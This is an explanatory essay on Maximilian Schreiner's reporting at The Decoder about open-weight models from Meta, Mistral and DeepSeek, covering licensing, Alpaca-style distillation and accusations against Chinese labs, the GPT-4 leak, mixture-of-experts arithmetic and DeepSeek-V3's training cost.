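# Maximilian Schreiner's reporting on open-weight AI models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek

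## Who is Maximilian Schreiner, and which reports on open-weight models are his?

Maximilian Schreiner is a journalist and the managing editor of The Decoder, a news site about artificial intelligence (AI) with its office in Hannover, Germany. He has covered AI for nearly a decade, including language models that anyone can download, such as those from Mistral AI in Paris and DeepSeek in China. He has a background in philosophy, and he says his question is whether machines can really think or are only getting better at faking it. He also works for heise KI PRO, which explains AI to professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

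According to The Decoder's *About us* page, the site is published by Deep Content, a digital media company that has belonged to the technology publisher heise medien since January 2024. Advertisements, sponsored posts and readers' subscriptions pay for it. The editorial team is small. Matthias Bastian, the co-founder and publisher, both runs the site and writes for it, and Jonathan Kemper, a freelance journalist, covers open models and Chinese AI laboratories. Schreiner is therefore one of several people at The Decoder who report on downloadable models, and anyone who knows only that an article appeared there can easily credit him with a colleague's work.

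### What a downloadable model is

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which news reports usually count as "parameters". During training, a computer adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights*, from July 2024, compares a model without its weights to an "empty shell". A developer who has only the architecture knows how many layers the network has and how they connect, but cannot get a useful answer out of it. Other developers want the trained weights because training takes a great deal of time and computing power.

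An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. One company may offer both. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop, in August 2026 and said it planned to open the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.2.

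Fortune called these models "open source", as The Decoder usually does and the companies like to do, but the label is disputed. Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software. For a language model, the nearest thing to source code is the training data and the code that ran the training, and most companies that publish weights release neither. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, concluded that DeepSeek was "at best 'open weights'". DeepSeek had not published its training data. It had described its filtering methods too abstractly for anyone to repeat them, and its public code for the V3 model did little more than load and compress the finished model. Outsiders therefore could not check the company's claims about how it had built the model.

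The same authors found DeepSeek's technical reports more detailed than those of several competitors and ranked it slightly above Meta's Llama models for openness. But OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, did far better on their index, which shows that developers can disclose more if they want to. The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025) calls DeepSeek-V3 "completely open source" because the company shared the weights, which looks generous by comparison. The site generally uses the phrase to mean only that the weights are shared.

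The licence is another reason to doubt the label. Even when a model's weights are public, its licence sets out what users may lawfully do with it. Open-source licences in the strict sense cannot exclude a group of users or a field of work, but several well-known open-weight models have been released under licences that do. DeepSeek first released V3 under a licence that allowed commercial use but prohibited military applications and fully automated legal services, as The Decoder reported at the time. A revised V3 followed in March 2025 under the much looser MIT licence. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million users to get its permission, as The Decoder's *Meta takes on OpenAI's GPT-4o with Llama 3 405B* mentions. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* describes stricter terms for Llama 4, which barred companies and individuals based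 in the European Union from using the models except as end users of someone else's product. Developers elsewhere had to display a "Built with Llama" label and begin the names of their own models with "Llama".

Licences can differ even among one company's models. Mistral AI's *Model weights* page lists Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. It lists Mistral Large under a research licence and the programming model Codestral under a licence for non-production use. A business that wants to use either of the last two has to ask Mistral for a commercial licence.

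The reporting repeatedly uses the terms fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. It generally takes far less computing than the original training and is the main thing outside developers do with downloaded weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Meta did this with its own models when it used text generated by the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to improve the two smaller versions. Companies object when competitors do it to their models. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a US official alleged in 2026 that DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

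A mixture-of-experts model passes each piece of text through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so it needs less computation than its total size suggests. Mixtral 8x7B uses two of its eight sub-networks at a time, or about 12 billion of its 45 billion parameters, as The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open-source LLM, surpassing GPT-3.5* (2023) explains.

### Short items and longer reports

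Many of Schreiner's articles are very short, a paragraph or two with a link to the source. A typical one, published by The Decoder in April 2024, covers Mixtral 8x22B. Mistral had put the model online through a file-sharing link and promised details later. Schreiner reported that it was a mixture of experts like its predecessor and told readers where they could try it. His other details came from early users, who said that it could take in 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once and needed 258 gigabytes of graphics memory.

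After Mistral formally announced the model, The Decoder published a longer report that repeated both figures. It added that the model uses 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters at a time, is licensed under Apache 2.0, and has a context window of 64,000 tokens, well below the 128,000 of GPT-4 and the 200,000 of Claude 3. The report also included Mistral's claim that the model performed best among open models.

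A longer report from November 2026 is certainly Schreiner's. It covers Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who looked for traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese open-weight models. US export controls restrict the sale of those chips to China. In his headline and summary, Schreiner attributes to DePue the claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax and Ant Group are using Blackwell chips, and that the hardware behind five training runs cost more than half a billion dollars.

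The method works because training starts from a set of initial numbers that leave faint traces in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, DePue described recovering these traces and searching for the combination of hardware and starting settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips. DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

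This evidence goes well beyond what Deccan Herald had reported months earlier, which was an official's allegation, published without technical evidence, that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell. DePue acknowledged that the evidence is still incomplete. The traces show what kind of chip created the weights, and they suggest but don't prove that the same kind was used for training. The half-billion-dollar estimate seems to depend on that inference. Nobody outside the four companies could have run this test without the weights, which is a practical difference between open and closed models.

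Schreiner's short items also cover models other than chatbots. In January 2025 he wrote in The Decoder about Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model. It has only 82 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest Llama, and its developers trained it on less than 100 hours of audio, yet it ranked first in a public ranking of such models. He also reported that Kokoro could not clone a voice and handled only American and British English. The developers released its weights under the Apache 2.0 license.

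Schreiner also covered models from other companies in The Decoder. In a 2025 item, he called FLUX.1 Krea [dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs and Krea AI, an "open" model. Anyone could download the weights, but the companies offered commercial licences separately. In September 2025 he reported on Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google had added controlled random noise during training so that nobody could trace the model's output back to a particular training text. This reduced the model's quality to roughly that of ordinary language models from five years before.

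Open models are a small part of his output. The Decoder listed ten articles under his name for the first five days of January 2025, nine of them in its research section. They covered turning video into 3D scenes, a manga generator and tests of whether language models can track other people's beliefs. None was about DeepSeek, whose V3 model had come out in late December.

### Who wrote which report

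The surest evidence that Schreiner wrote an article is the short biographical note at its foot or its listing on his author page at The Decoder. The Mixtral 8x22B item has both. Author notes also show that he wrote a March 2023 report on Alpaca, a cheap model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's LLaMA, and reports in June and July 2023 on leaked details of GPT-4's architecture. GPT-4 is a closed model, but the leak is relevant to the later coverage of Mistral because it described a mixture of experts.

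Bastian wrote most of the early reporting on Meta, including The Decoder's reports on the first LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for open source in 2023. His name is also on the report about DeepSeek-V3's release and an item about Teuken-7B, a European research project's model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Kemper wrote the report on Llama 2 and bioterrorism. His current beat seems fairly new, since an older version of The Decoder's team page listed him as writing about AI tools for work and creative life.

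Available copies of eight other reports have no byline, so they can safely be credited only to The Decoder. Six have already been mentioned, from the longer pieces on Mixtral to the one on Llama 4. The other two are *Mixtral*, the brief first notice of Mixtral 8x7B, and *'Inscrutable Wizards'*, a profile of DeepSeek's founder and staff.

| Author | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiner | March 2023 | Alpaca |
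| Schreiner | June and July 2023 | Leak of GPT-4's architecture (closed model) |
| Schreiner | April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B, short item |
| Schreiner | January 2025 | Kokoro, short item |
| Schreiner | 2025 | FLUX.1 Krea [dev], short item |
| Schreiner | September 2025 | VaultGemma, short item |
| Schreiner | November 2026 | Blackwell traces in Chinese models |
| Bastian | February 2023 | LLaMA |
| Bastian | June 2023 | Zuckerberg's open-source plans |
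| Bastian | July 2023 | Llama 2 |
| Bastian | November 2024 | Teuken-7B, short item |
| Bastian | December 2024 | Release of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Kemper | 2023 | Llama 2 and bioterrorism |
| Not shown | December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, first notice |
| Not shown | December 2023, updated January 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B, longer report |
| Not shown | April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B, longer report |
| Not shown | July 2024 | Llama 3 405B, before release |
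| Not shown | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, at release |
| Not shown | December 2024, updated March 2025 | Cost of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Not shown | Early 2025 | DeepSeek's founding team |
| Not shown | April 2025 | Llama 4 |

Schreiner may have written the first notice of Mixtral 8x7B. It calls the model "essentially a small GPT-4", and he had reported on GPT-4's design that summer. But Bastian or Kemper could have read those reports and drawn the same comparison. Schreiner wrote the short item on Mixtral 8x22B, but that doesn't establish who wrote the longer one. No report on Llama 3, Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen models is confirmed as his, and the only firm evidence that he covered DeepSeek and Kimi is the Blackwell report.

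This matters most where the coverage takes a position. *'Inscrutable Wizards'* says there would be "poetic justice" if DeepSeek had trained on the output of Western models, as suspected, given how Western companies had used copyrighted work. That opinion may or may not be Schreiner's. Not all of the site's writers accept the companies' claims of openness. In the report on the first LLaMA, Bastian called Meta's description of its models as "compatible with open-sourcing" questionable, because people who put text on the internet have not agreed to its use in training. The unsigned article on DeepSeek-V3's cost contains no such reservation about the term.

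Schreiner's confirmed short items are much less informative. They mostly relay what a company or early users said about a new model. The claim about VaultGemma's privacy, for example, is Google's rather than his own.

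## Can a cheap copy undercut a closed model?

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small language model from Meta on text written by one of OpenAI's models. They reported that the result followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model did. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600. Schreiner covered it for The Decoder in *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. Unlike most of his short items, this one draws a conclusion about the AI business, which can now be checked against more than three years of evidence.

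### How the Stanford team made Alpaca

The team started from the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had just announced. A model like LLaMA can continue a text but often fails to do what a user asks. OpenAI had dealt with this by fine-tuning its models on examples of instructions and good answers, which it did not release. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explain in *Alpaca* how they got substitutes from text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family that anyone could use for a fee.

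They began with 175 instruction-answer pairs that people had written for an earlier project. They prompted text-davinci-003 with examples from this set to generate more, which produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the new pairs, which took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and would cost less than $100 from most cloud providers.

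The $600 excludes by far the largest expense, the training of LLaMA itself, which Meta had already paid for. The Stanford group paid only to turn that existing model into an assistant, so its figure is a poor guide to the cost of building a model from scratch.

The five student authors compared the two models by reading pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With only 179 judgements, the result would be compatible with a real preference of up to about 57 percent for either model. The authors acknowledged that the test might be too small and too narrow. They also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost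 that status in 1974.

Schreiner reported the more frequent hallucinations and attributed the blind test to the team. He did not mention that the judges were Alpaca's authors. The article's introduction says without qualification that the researchers achieved "similar performance".

### What Schreiner and Yudkowsky concluded

The Stanford group presented Alpaca as a tool for academics, who had no comparable model to study. The group prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to develop competing models with its output. Schreiner took this clause as a sign that OpenAI knew its output could be used to build replicas. Larger versions of LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters, had leaked by then. He wrote in The Decoder that larger copies were therefore "conceivable", perhaps trained on the output of the newer GPT-4, and that companies or crowdfunded projects could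 easily afford them.

Schreiner quoted a stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). Yudkowsky said that a company that gives wide access to its model, even for money, is "giving away your business crown jewels", because competitors can nearly clone the model without building their own fine-tuning data. He did not expect the law to help much. No court had yet decided whether a company could stop others from selling a model trained on its output, and even if one ruled that it could, he thought the copies would appear on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

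Schreiner's own prediction was the more modest of the two, and it soon came true. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists several models that followed Alpaca within months, including Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All. One group had indeed used GPT-4's output. Vicuna's developers claimed their model reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but the paper gives good reasons to doubt such figures.

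### Does a copy gain ability or only style?

Gudibande and colleagues built their own imitations of ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on conversations with it, most of which users had posted online. At first the results looked as good as Alpaca's. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated some 70 percent of the imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

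The researchers then gave the models tests with right and wrong answers, including Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They also trained separate copies on 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble that test. The scores below are the percentage of answers that matched the correct one; ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
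|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix made both models worse at facts but taught them to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81 percent of the time. Nearly all of the imitation's answers sounded authoritative, including wrong ones, and crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the errors. This probably also explains part of Alpaca's near-tie, since the Stanford students were judging general writing tasks without an answer key.

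The study undermines Yudkowsky's claim less than its title suggests. Yudkowsky had said that a rival could skip building its own fine-tuning data, and Gudibande and colleagues agreed that this works if the rival already has an equally strong base model. The narrow training also helped on its chosen task, closing about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller LLaMA and nearly two thirds for the larger one. But a modest number of conversations could not make up for a weak base model. A larger base model helped far more than additional ChatGPT text.

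These results cover only small models from 2023 and simple fine-tuning. The researchers noted that a closed model might be more useful to an imitator as a judge in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The Chinese companies in the later dispute have much stronger base models than LLaMA, and Anthropic alleges that at least one of them, DeepSeek, used Anthropic's model Claude as such a judge.

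### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026, it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways of hiding its requests, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony to the committee that April, Mahmood said that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

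Anthropic gave the first detailed figures later in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the most famous of the accused, but its share was only about one percent of the total. That was still about three times the number of examples in Alpaca's training set. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

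Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical infrastructure, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but the post doesn't include the records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, which it says the campaigns undermine.

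None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Alibaba also had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of a still larger campaign. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation common practice in the industry and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some researchers outside the government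 also objected, saying they saw no evidence of distillation and pointing to technical innovations in the model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers: over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation too, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). It is now hard to call the accusations baseless, although they still come mostly from the companies' competitors.

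Assessments of how much the copied text improved the Chinese models differ widely. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US security and law-enforcement agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much their models improved. Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, though OpenAI itself had published that model's weights.

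EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American ones with far less computing power. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so a substantial benefit is plausible.

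Even so, these models are not cheap copies the way Alpaca was. Will DePue, whose work Schreiner covered in November 2026, estimated the hardware behind five Chinese training runs at more than half a billion dollars. Copying has not closed the gap either. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. An imitator can't collect a model's output until the model is released, as MiniMax's sudden change of target illustrates. Yudkowsky's "nearly clone" was too strong, but a closed company that sells access does seem to give its rivals useful training material.

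### Can anyone stop it?

Anthropic responded by looking for suspicious patterns in requests, checking some kinds of accounts more strictly and sharing information with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended similar steps, including subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers.

The US government's other measures have been weak. In an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The government promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026) was unimpressed in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, noting that the administration had also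 held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Uren doubts that tougher action would achieve much. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so grey-market resellers supply it to students, programmers and companies there at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. These resellers are Claude's strongest price competition in this market. Some keep their prices down by selling records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers, who can then get Claude's answers without opening an account. The Berkeley researchers had shown in 2023 that this was possible when they collected most of their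 ChatGPT conversations from the web.

Yudkowsky's prediction about BitTorrent has not had a proper test. The US response so far has been account bans, warnings and threatened sanctions. Chinese laboratories have not needed to hide, and DeepSeek publishes its weights under its own name. But Yudkowsky's underlying point holds for any model released this way, because a court order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

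### Is there a double standard?

The Decoder had taken a side in this argument early in 2025, in an unsigned profile of DeepSeek. It reported that DeepSeek's models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, which suggested that they might have learned from ChatGPT's output. This was weak evidence, since ChatGPT's answers were all over the web by then and a model could pick them up there. The Decoder added that most Western AI companies prohibit training on their models' output while facing copyright lawsuits of their own. It called this "blatant double standards" and asked who gets to set the rules.

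The remark has a good deal of merit. AI companies trained on books and articles without their authors' consent, and some of their products now compete with those authors. The companies then forbade others to use their models' output to build competing products. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusation alongside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement over books. Distillation itself is also respectable. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, and the Stanford team openly published its use of OpenAI's output.

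The main objection is to how the Chinese companies allegedly got the text. Anthropic describes networks of accounts that resellers opened with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, some belonging to legitimate customers. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own users' requests, including passwords and confidential company documents, to Claude. Those users had no part in any copyright dispute. And the writers whose work went into Claude or ChatGPT gain nothing when a second company copies the result, so "poetic justice" doesn't describe their situation well.

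The Decoder made its remark a year before Anthropic made these allegations, and the remark was only about training on another model's output. On that point the charge of inconsistency is fair, at least against companies that defend training on other people's work without permission. The inconsistency does not excuse fraud or the exposure of customers' data, which would be wrong whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had done to authors.

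## Did Mistral and DeepSeek catch up with the closed laboratories?

A rival can copy a closed model's answers, and also its design if that becomes known. In the summer of 2023, Schreiner reported on what appeared to be the design of GPT-4, which OpenAI had kept secret. Mistral and DeepSeek later released open-weight models of the same general kind. Mistral's first one equalled GPT-3.5 but fell well short of GPT-4. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 family, at the end of 2024. The closed laboratories have continued to improve their models since then, and in December 2026 the best open-weight model is about three months behind theirs.

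### The GPT-4 leak

Schreiner published the first version of The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* on June 28, 2023. His source was George Hotz, a hacker who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai. According to Hotz, GPT-4 was a mixture of experts that combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.76 trillion. OpenAI had not commented, but Schreiner called the rumours "credible" because other AI experts had replied to Hotz on Twitter that they were very likely true.

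On July 11, Schreiner added figures from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, after details of its paywalled report leaked. According to these figures, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which process any given token. It was trained on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of around $63 million. Schreiner wrote that this confirmed most of what Hotz and others had said. The total does match, since 16 times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, but the number and size of the experts differ from what Hotz had said. Schreiner was also less careful in the update. In June he had written that GPT-4 "is rumored" to have this design, but in July he stated the new figures as facts, although OpenAI still had not confirmed them.

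Schreiner opened the update with a claim from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because "what they've built is replicable", not because of any danger to humanity. A list of parameter counts can't establish why OpenAI kept them secret, but the claim about replication was easier to test. Patel and Wong expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Baidu and several others to match GPT-4 "in the near term", but did not name Mistral or DeepSeek.

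Schreiner suggested that open-source developers could now try the same design. He noted that the idea was nearly 30 years old and that Google had already used it in a large language model. He added that GPT-4's success might also have depended on the right training data and enough computing power, and Mistral's first attempt supported that view.

### Mixtral and its two parameter counts

When The Decoder likened Mixtral 8x7B to a small GPT-4 in December 2023, Mistral had not published any test results. The comparison could therefore only be about the models' designs, and GPT-4's design was known only from rumours.

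In each layer of Mixtral, a small network called a router scores eight experts for the current token, picks the best two and blends their outputs. The rest of the model, mainly the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, processes every token. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) gives 46.7 billion parameters in total and 12.9 billion in use for each token, slightly more than the 45 and 12 billion that The Decoder reported. Those two numbers are enough to work out the size of the parts:

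- shared part + 8 experts = 46.7 billion
- shared part + 2 experts = 12.9 billion

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 33.8 billion parameters for six experts, or about 5.6 billion each. Of the active parameters, two experts have 11.3 billion and the shared part has the remaining 1.6 billion. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), published a month later, gives dimensions that agree with this. Each expert has three grids of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 5.64 billion parameters.

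The same arithmetic also accounts for the "7B" in Mixtral 8x7B. One expert plus the shared part has about 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's earlier 7B model. Multiplying by eight gives 56 billion, which is more than the model's total because it counts the shared part eight times. Mixtral 8x22B is named the same way. Its 141 billion total and 39 billion active parameters imply 17 billion per expert and 5 billion in the shared part, which add up to 22 billion.

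A computer has to hold the whole model in memory because any of the experts may be used for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, which is common, Mixtral 8x7B takes up about 93 gigabytes, although the parameters used for a single token would fit into 26. At the same precision, the larger model needs about 280 gigabytes, close to the 258 given in Schreiner's short item for The Decoder.

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), so Mixtral 8x7B needs about 26 billion operations per token, while an ordinary model of its full size would need 93 billion. Mistral AI's claim that Mixtral runs at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model overstates the savings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that routing and loading several experts add some overhead, which varies with the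 number of tokens that a computer handles together. If the router chose experts at random, a batch of *b* tokens would use on average 8 × (1 − 0.75^*b*) experts in a layer. That is two experts for a single token but 7.2 for a batch of eight, so a busy server reads nearly the whole model from memory.

Mistral's publications also correct part of Schreiner's account of the design. He described the experts as different models that can specialise, and suggested that separate teams at OpenAI might have worked on separate parts of GPT-4. Mistral trained its experts and routers together. Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation by subject and found almost none. The router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style technical papers over the experts in much the same way. Its choices depended more on form than on subject. For example, it sent the indentation in computer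 code to the same experts. The word "expert" is therefore misleading for Mixtral, though OpenAI may have done things differently.

Mixtral was a small model that performed about as well as GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 70.6 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0, while GPT-4 scored 85 to 90 depending on the method. In the LMSys ranking, where people choose between two models' answers, Mixtral had 1,121 points in December 2023, against 1,117 for the best GPT-3.5 and 1,243 for the newest GPT-4. The 122-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 means that people would prefer GPT-4's answer about two times out of three. The Decoder reasonably concluded in January 2024 that many organisations could now reach the level of GPT-3.5, "but GPT-4 remains unmatched".

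### DeepSeek's origins and its results

DeepSeek, the company that changed this, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to The Decoder's profile from early 2025, Liang Wenfeng founded the fund with two classmates in or before 2015. It traded with mathematical models and within six years managed about 13 billion euros. In 2021 Liang began buying Nvidia chips for what he called a side project, and High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of them before US export restrictions took effect. DeepSeek opened in May 2023 with High-Flyer as its only backer.

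The profile portrays DeepSeek as more of a research institute than a business. Between 100 and 140 of its 200 to 300 employees develop models. Liang hires mainly new graduates and doctoral students who have published well but have little industry experience, and pays them as much as ByteDance, which offers the highest salaries for AI engineers in China. He said there was probably no commercial case for basic research.

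Fortune (2025) adds a more practical motive for High-Flyer's turn to advanced AI. Regulators had cracked down on computer-driven trading, and the fund had suffered losses, with its assets reportedly falling to $8 billion. Under further pressure, it turned to advanced AI, which the Chinese government wanted to promote. The Decoder mentioned DeepSeek's relationship with the government only briefly, saying that it "remains unclear". Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support had played a substantial part in China's open-weight models generally, but this does not clarify DeepSeek's own ties.

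The Decoder's other political concern was that DeepSeek's models, like all Chinese models, must comply with state censorship, though it gave no examples. Running the model on one's own computer avoids any filter on DeepSeek's servers, but any censorship the company trained into the weights remains unless someone removes it with further training.

The Decoder claimed more for V3's performance than DeepSeek did. It wrote that V3 "performs better than leading commercial AI systems" in independent tests, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called the model "comparable" to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was ahead in mathematics and competitive programming, behind both in factual knowledge in English, and slightly behind Claude in software engineering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, supports DeepSeek's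 more modest claim. It combined four tests from that period into one score, and V3 got 94.1, while GPT-4o, released seven months before V3, got 95.5.

V3 took the same design much further than Mixtral. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), it picks eight of the 256 experts in a layer, in addition to a shared expert that handles every token.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
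|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 16 | 2 | 1.8 trillion | at least 222 billion | at least 12% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 2 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256, plus shared | 8, plus shared | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |

R1, which followed in January 2025, is V3's base model with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek explains the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This training alone raised an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes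 mixed Chinese and English. For R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

The Decoder put R1 level with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out four months before. That was a little generous. R1 started 12.1 points behind on the tests of Cloutier and colleagues, and a revised version closed the gap only in May 2025. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, even the revised version did not catch up with o1, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

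Cloutier and colleagues also say that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, which is hard to believe of a model that had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues explain its appeal better. People chose V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The Decoder's profile quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that DeepSeek had trained V3 "on a joke of a budget". The budget in question is $5.576 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company arrives at it by counting the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips ran and multiplying by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

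| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million hours. This estimate doesn't show how many hours DeepSeek actually used.

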